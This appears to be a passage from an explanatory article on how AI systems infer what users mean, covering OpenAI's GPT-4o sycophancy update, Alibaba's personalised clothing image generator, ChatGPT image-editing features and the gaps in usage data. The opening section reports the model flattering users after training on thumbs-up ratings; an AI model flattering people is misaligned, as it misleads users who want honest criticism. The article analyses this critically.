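Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI observed both the flattery and the favourable test results. Its explanation for the flattery is plausible, but it doesn't report testing the changes one at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs ratings remains uncertain.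 OpenAI also says that memory made flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference". That is true, but more choice of defaults would only partly address what went wrong. Someone who asks for an opinion on a business plan may be asking for criticism or for encouragement. If she wants criticism, she may still enjoy praise and give it a thumbs-up, or resent the criticism and give it a thumbs-down. The rating records how she felt about the answer, and training on it can teach the system an interpretation of her request that she did not intend.

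Approval is probably a better guide to meaning for workout music, because a listener who wanted guitar has little reason to like a track without it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data in training risky. The evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that the ratings can help find faults even if they make a poor training target. OpenAI says the signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

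### Product pictures at Alibaba

Few companies have published results from a personalised image generator in commercial use. One exception is the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where merchants use such a system to design clothes. *Sell It Before You Make It* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a merchant types a few phrases, sees five pictures of a possible garment, and selects those she likes. If she likes none, she changes the prompt. She can advertise a garment she has selected and have it made only if enough people order it.

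The system learns from these selections and from facts about the merchant, such as her usual style and price level. A reward model predicts which of the five pictures she will choose, and the image generator receives the same facts as an extra input. In one example, two stores entered "dress,v-neck,slim-fit,long sleeves,long-hair model". One got a minimalist dress with bell sleeves and the other got a luxurious one with sequins. Each matched the store's earlier choices. A store's style changes slowly, which makes a default easier to learn from its history.

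Lin and colleagues tested the reward model on data from 54,995 users. It ranked a selected picture above a rejected one about 96% of the time, compared with 71% for the best general scorer. On Pick-a-Pic, the figures were 76% and 74%. Lin and colleagues suggest that personal taste matters more at Alibaba because all five pictures already fit the prompt. But they didn't test a version of the reward model without information about the merchant, so the large gap may be partly because the reward model, unlike the general scorers, was trained on Alibaba's data.

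The business results compare AI-generated items with items designed by people in the same store.

| Measure | Relative change for AI-generated items |
|---|---|
| Clicks per view in search results | +17.81% |
| Clicks per view in recommendations | +13.35% |
| Conversion rate (purchases) | +17.27% |

The percentages are relative, so a rise of 17.81% would turn 40 clicks per thousand views into about 47. The comparison was with human designs, not unpersonalised AI images, so the percentages don't measure the benefit of personalisation. Lin and colleagues attribute the gains to more attractive digital models wearing the clothes, and to a process that brings designs to market in days instead of months. Eight fashion experts, who didn't know which pictures came from AI, rated the AI-generated ones slightly lower overall, at 1.67 out of 2 compared with 1.77.

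Clicks are weak evidence of intention here because the merchant wrote the prompt and shoppers did the clicking. A merchant who wanted plain sleeves might have accepted sequins because all five pictures had them, and the dress might still have sold well. Those sales wouldn't show that the design matched her intention. Clicks are also weak evidence of what the shopper wanted, since she may have been curious or liked the fashion model rather than the dress. A better measure would be how often merchants accept one of the first five pictures, with and without personalisation.

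### References, memory and corrections in ChatGPT

*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (OpenAI, 8 September 2026) presented a tool for sketching the picture first and templates for structuring a prompt. These gave ChatGPT users more ways to convey what they meant without writing longer prompts. A sketch can show where things go, which is tedious to describe. A template is quick, but it brings in its designer's choices.

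Users can also attach a correction to part of an image. TechRadar's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 is out* describes clicking on an object and writing a comment such as "change this to blue". Unlike a choice among pictures, this shows the system exactly which detail was wrong. It works best when the picture is already close to what the user wanted. Someone who got a church instead of a registry office would do better to start again. A correction can also change other parts of the picture. PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing* warns that complex layouts and text may still need checking by hand.

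The next version, Images 2.6, followed on 4 November. Ticong explains in *ChatGPT Can Now Turn Photos Into Animated GIFs With Images 2.6* that users can save a photograph under a name and bring it into a later conversation by typing @ and the name. ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026) also describes the feature, which gives the system a memory for content, such as what a user's dog looks like. Unlike with a learned taste profile, the user decides when to apply this memory.

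Written preferences are closer to a style profile. In its 2025 post on GPT-4o, OpenAI pointed to custom instructions, which tell ChatGPT how to behave, and promised a choice of several default personalities. Users can read and edit their custom instructions, as they can with ViPer's profiles. Such instructions suit lasting preferences like "be blunt" better than they suit what someone wants from a single picture.

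In OpenAI's image generation tool, the chat model decides when to generate an image during a conversation, so it could ask a clarifying question first. The documentation describes automatic revision of the prompt but gives no rule for when the model should ask about it. A developer who wants the system to check which animal has the scarf can write an instruction telling it to ask. Otherwise, the user gets a chance to object after the picture appears.

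### What usage records leave out

Companies seldom publish comparisons of users who had a feature with similar users who did not. OpenAI's 12-fold increase compares responses before and after a change, and Alibaba's figures compare different products. A control group also isn't enough if the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update on a small group of users before release and the results looked good, but the company was measuring approval and usage.

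Image counts are even harder to interpret. OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week in September 2026, and Ticong gives 4 billion in November. The two totals may not cover the same products, and even a true increase might not mean that users are more satisfied, because one user who needs five attempts adds as many images as five users who are happy with their first.

Users who give up are the hardest to study. TechRadar's reviewer reports usually giving up and starting again, before the new editing tools, after ChatGPT got a picture wrong several times. Someone who closes the application instead leaves a prompt and some unwanted pictures, but no record of the picture they wanted.

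This can distort what a company learns about its users. Suppose 100 people type "a wedding" and the system always draws a church first. Seventy meant a church and accept the picture. Of the other 30, half correct the prompt until they get what they wanted, and half leave. The company then records 85 accepted pictures, 82% of which show churches. If it used that share to decide whether to ask "what kind of wedding?", it would value the question at 0.18, when the true value, before subtracting the user's effort, is 0.30.
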